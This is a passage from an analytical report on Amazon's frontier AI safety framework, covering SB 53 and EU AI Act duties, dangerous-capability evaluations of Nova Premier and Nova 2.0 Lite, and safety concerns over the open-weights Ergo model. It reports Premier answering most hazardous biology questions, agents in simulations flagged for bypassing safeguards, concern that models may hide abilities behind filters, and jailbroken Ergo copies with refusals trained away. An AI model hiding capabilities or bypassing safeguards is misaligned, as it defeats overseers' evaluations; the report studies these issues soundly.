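Amazon could have kept the promise without changing the Framework, if it reviewed the text and decided that it needed no changes. But the company never promised to announce the outcome of a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether one took place. The Framework also has no version number or list of changes, which would make a minor revision easy to miss.

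### Whether the law now requires the same things

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes promises like Amazon's legally binding on the companies it covers. A "large frontier developer" must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law also covers developers' internal use of their own models, which Amazon's Framework does not clearly cover. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), these developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their framework.

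California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Failing to publish or update the required framework could count as a violation. A $1 million penalty is small for Amazon, so bad publicity from a case would probably matter more. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework, and Amazon's vaguer terms, such as "material uplift", would make a violation hard to prove.

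It is unclear whether SB 53 covers Amazon. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises developers to check both their models and their revenue against the law's definitions. Amazon exceeds the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. The other test is whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Amazon did not disclose the figure for Nova Premier. Anthropic removed any doubt about its own position by publishing a separate compliance document, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

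Amazon's position is clearer in Europe, where the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The European Commission lists Amazon as a signer, so Amazon has accepted this duty for any of its models that pose systemic risk. Because this framework goes to a regulator, Amazon may have written a fuller one that the public has not seen.

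The current public Framework might not satisfy the code. According to the extract in METR's comparison, signers must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Amazon's single threshold per area would meet the second condition only while its models stay below it. It is doubtful that the thresholds are measurable, since Amazon has not put a figure on "material uplift" in either the CBRN or the cyber threshold.

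## How Amazon has applied its framework to Nova and Ergo

Amazon has published two detailed evaluations under the Framework, of Nova Premier in July 2025 and of Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. Its researchers judged both models below all three thresholds and safe for public release. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, is a harder case because anyone can download it and no evaluation of it under the Framework is publicly known.

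In both Nova evaluations, Amazon runs automated benchmarks, and then people try to get dangerous help out of the model. An outside assessor, Nemesys Insights, does much of the CBRN weapons evaluation. METR reviews the results on automated AI research, and Amazon's own staff evaluate hacking.

| Test | What it measures | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 82% | 84% | 82% |
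| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemical weapons | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the right fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding and fixing such faults in open-ended answers | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in difficult virology work | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | Hacking exercises | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
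| Cybench, guided | The same exercises with step-by-step guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

### Nova Premier

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Premier knew slightly more about hazardous biology and chemistry and was much better at correcting laboratory procedures.

Nemesys then put 120 biology questions to Premier, and three subject experts blind-scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 65% (78 questions) directly. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Experts had marked some of the questions as ones the model should definitely not answer, and it directly answered 44 of these, or 61%.

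Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. It described its analysis as limited and exploratory. The exercise scored only the model's own answers, so it was not an uplift study.

The published results include little on other kinds of weapon. In its launch report, Amazon (2025) named the Gomes Group as a tester for chemistry, Nemesys for threats to nuclear facilities and Deloitte for biological weapons, but gave no results from any of them. Amazon also mentioned uplift studies with Nemesys, but the July evaluation does not describe a controlled trial.

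Amazon tested hacking ability with 40 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to recover a hidden string. Premier solved no more of them than Pro, although it scored higher on security knowledge. Amazon's internal security teams also tried to get Premier to produce malware and asked it to find flaws in unpatched versions of open-source software. They judged that its guardrails held and that the model was below the threshold.

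This reasoning confuses the model's maximal capability with the strength of its safeguards, though the Framework tests the two separately. In one exercise, a content filter stopped Premier before it finished its attack. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that some failures on code-breaking puzzles reflected safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If so, the low scores partly measure the safeguards, and someone who removed them would have a better hacking tool than the scores suggest, although this matters less while Amazon runs the model on its own servers.

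The evidence on automated AI research is firmer. Amazon tested Premier on tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. Premier made sensible plans but rarely carried them through. On one task it submitted a repaired model that crashed, and on another its program ran but did no better than the starting point. METR rescored Premier's work on six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR concluded that Premier was below the threshold and that better prompting or light fine-tuning would probably not change this.

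METR's one reservation was that Amazon's filters were running during some of the trials it reviewed. It recommended repeating certain tests with the filters off, in case the model was hiding abilities.

Amazon also ran 100 rounds of a simulation in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal. A panel of AI judges scored how safely they behaved. The evaluation flagged the behaviour of 32.2% of the Premier agents, against 17.4% for Pro. Krishna and colleagues attribute the rise to Premier's more complex interactions and note that, on review, no behaviour crossed a threshold. But the judges looked for conduct such as unsafe tool use and bypassing safeguards, while the Framework's thresholds concern capability, so even a near doubling in the share of agents flagged could not have crossed one.

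### No cut-off set beforehand

Neither evaluation gives a preset score that would have counted as crossing a threshold. Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold is "based on results from evaluations". Amazon then shares prompts and answers with the outside assessors, who judge whether the model is within the thresholds. The launch report mentions work with Nemesys to formalise the CBRN thresholds and metrics but gives no figures.

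The July evaluation of Premier did not include the virology test, so Premier's score was not published until January 2026, about nine months after the model's release. Premier scored 30% and Lite 29%. Expert virologists average 22.1%, even with internet access, according to Krishna and colleagues in their evaluation of Lite.

Amazon can reasonably reply that solving hard laboratory problems on paper falls far short of guiding a novice through making and using a weapon. A single cut-off on one benchmark would also be crude. But if outscoring the experts isn't enough to cross Amazon's threshold, it is hard to know what score would be. Amazon could also gradually come to accept much more capable models as safe, because each new one may be only slightly more capable than one it has already called safe.

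Amazon's argument for release therefore rests on judgement. Its researchers accept that each model has more knowledge than the last, but point to the models' failures on practical tasks. They also cite the outside reviewers and say that filters and monitoring will address much of the remaining risk.

### Nova 2.0 Lite

Nemesys did a much larger study of Lite, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model was below the "overall" CBRN threshold but found a meaningful uplift in one area, the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

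This is probably the best public example of testing under the Framework leading to a product change. However, the published account does not give the size of the uplift or the design of the study, or mention a retest with the new filters in place. It states that Lite was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but gives no separate verdict for radiological ones. The Framework's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one of the four should be enough to cross it. Perhaps the uplift was too small to be "material", or perhaps the model helped with planning but not with reliably building anything, but Krishna and colleagues do not explain which.

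On the hacking exercises, Lite solved four of 40 without guidance, while Premier and Pro had each solved one. With guidance it solved six, up from three. Krishna and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement, but the gain is 7.5 percentage points. Lite solved four times as many exercises unguided and twice as many guided. Most of the gain came on easy exercises. On harder ones, Lite often identified a flaw but could not turn it into a working attack.

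Amazon's testers also connected the model to Hack The Box, which provides realistic practice networks. They let it work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They saw a marginal improvement in cloud security tests and concluded that Lite would not enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit new, high-value flaws. Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for either model's hacking results, which is a real gap because Amazon has an interest in its models being found safe.

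METR again concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated AI research. METR said it relied mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave it information to help rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities and to estimate the longest time Amazon could have used the model internally before release. The information about internal use is useful because the Framework does not clearly cover it.

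Krishna and colleagues write in both evaluations that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release, but METR's published statement on Lite covers only the one threshold.

### When Amazon published the results

For Premier, Amazon kept its promise in the Framework to publish evaluation information at launch. Its report of 30 April 2025 names the benchmarks and several outside testers and states that the model was below all three thresholds, but it gives no scores for the dangerous-capability tests. The scores came out in July, so customers had been able to use the model for more than two months before they could read that it had answered 61% of the questions it should have refused.

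Lite went on sale on 2 December 2025, according to AWS's *Nova 2 Lite*, and the detailed evaluation is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks later. Amazon also issued a technical report on the whole Nova 2 family in December and a service card for Lite. Amazon kept its promise if either document gave the outcome of the evaluation at launch, as Premier's report had done.

Besides Lite, the Nova 2 family included Pro, Omni and Sonic, and Amazon offered some of the family only in preview. The January evaluation covers only Lite, although Krishna and colleagues consider it indicative for Nova Act, which runs on a customised Lite. They promised reports on further Nova models "as they are made generally available", so the promise did not cover models still in preview. The Framework does not specify whether a preview counts as a launch, even though a preview can already give customers access to a model.

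The other members did go through some safety testing. A Red Hat document describes work with Amazon to test all four Nova 2 models using Chatterbox, an automated platform for testing the safety and security of generative AI. This automated testing is useful during development, but it doesn't replace an uplift study.

### The move to Ergo

In July 2026 Amazon wound down most of its Nova models. On 1 December it released Ergo, its first open-weights model developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), handles only text, and specialises in programming and long tasks it carries out by itself.

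Amazon reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, compared with 71.3 for Opus 5.5 and 71.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 75.2, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weights model, scored 77.9. Ergo looks somewhat better on DeepSWE than on an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, where it gets 38 points and Kimi 47, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026) by the German site KIberblick.

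These scores are a good reason not to assume that the Nova results apply to Ergo, though none of them measures danger. Lite's main weakness at hacking was that it could not turn its analysis into working code over many steps, and Amazon designed Ergo for long, multi-step software work. A new evaluation therefore seems most needed for the hacking threshold. Ergo looks further from fully automating AI research, since it scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, compared with 57.5 for Opus 5.5. Coding scores are weak evidence either way about the risk from CBRN weapons.

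Amazon's announcement makes claims about performance, speed and cost but does not mention a safety evaluation. Neither does the coverage in Fortune and on Slashdot, nor KIberblick's review, which lists the licence and the model cards on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models) and Bedrock among its sources. No technical report like those for Nova has turned up. Amazon may still have run an evaluation and published it, and the two model cards are where it would normally appear.

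It is also early to expect a detailed report on Ergo, which would appear around February 2027 if Amazon keeps to its pace with Nova. But a delay matters more with open weights. Amazon could restrict or withdraw Premier if a reader of the July report spotted a serious problem, whereas it cannot recall copies of Ergo. A report at launch would also have been a good way to show that Amazon had considered the security risks before releasing the weights, as it agreed to do in the White House commitments.

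### Which safeguards survive a download

Amazon still controls the copy of Ergo it runs on Bedrock, but most of the safeguards listed in the Amazon Framework stop working or become much weaker once someone else has the weights.

| Safeguard | On Amazon's servers | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | Works | Partly works; a user can supply or train in the missing knowledge |
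| Training the model to refuse | Works, imperfectly | Partly works; further training can remove it |
| Resistance to harmful fine-tuning | Amazon can also control access to fine-tuning | Partly works at best; an attacker can keep trying |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work | Gone, unless the user chooses to install some |
| Monitoring for abuse | Possible | Gone |
| Response to incidents | Amazon can block users and fix the model | Amazon can issue a new version but cannot recall the old one |
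| Protection of the weights | Works | No longer relevant |

Removing dangerous material from the training data probably holds up best, because a user who wants that knowledge back has to find it elsewhere. This works better for biology and chemistry than for hacking, because a good programming model needs knowledge of security flaws to fix them. Amazon could hardly remove that knowledge without making Ergo worse at programming.

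Refusal training has already proved fragile. KIberblick reported on 2 December, a day after the release, that altered versions of Ergo with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face. The licence forbids attacking other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the safeguards. These terms give Amazon grounds to act against a company that openly breaks them, but they will not deter an anonymous attacker. Amazon also has some influence over large hosts, because companies with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate contract to offer Ergo as a hosted service.

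Cost is a practical barrier. The smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four or eight current data-centre graphics cards, depending on the card. A home computer can't run it, but an attacker could rent the hardware or use an altered copy that someone else hosts.

The Nova evaluations are also a weaker precedent for Ergo because a downloaded model loses its filters. Amazon dealt with Lite's radiological uplift through filters and monitoring, and could use neither on a downloaded copy of Ergo with the same problem. A sound evaluation of an open model would have to switch off the filters, as METR recommended for some of Premier's tests, and try to train away the refusals, because users will do both. Amazon's promise to retest models before major updates is also weaker for Ergo, because other people can update it without telling Amazon.

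### The case for releasing the weights

Under the Framework, a model below every threshold needs none of these safeguards before release. If Amazon tested Ergo properly and found it below all three thresholds, publishing the weights was consistent with its promise.

Open weights also have benefits. Amazon's customers asked for control over their AI, including the ability to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it to their own data. KIberblick adds that this suits companies that do not want to hand their data to a provider, and *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) notes that Ergo gives customers an alternative to Chinese open models. Safety researchers can study Ergo directly and test it for dangerous abilities without Amazon's permission, which no outsider could do with Nova.

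The most important argument is that Ergo may add little to the existing risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and beats Ergo on most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's table, so an attacker did not need Ergo to get a strong open model for writing code. On this view, Ergo provides little uplift if other open models count as existing tools.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Ergo outscored every other open model on Amazon's private software tasks, with 65.4% against Kimi's 58.6%, so it may well be the best open model for some kinds of work. Coding scores also don't show how much each model would help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which depends on what was in its training data and how easily people can remove its refusals. Amazon would have to test both models for dangerous capabilities to show that Ergo adds no risk.
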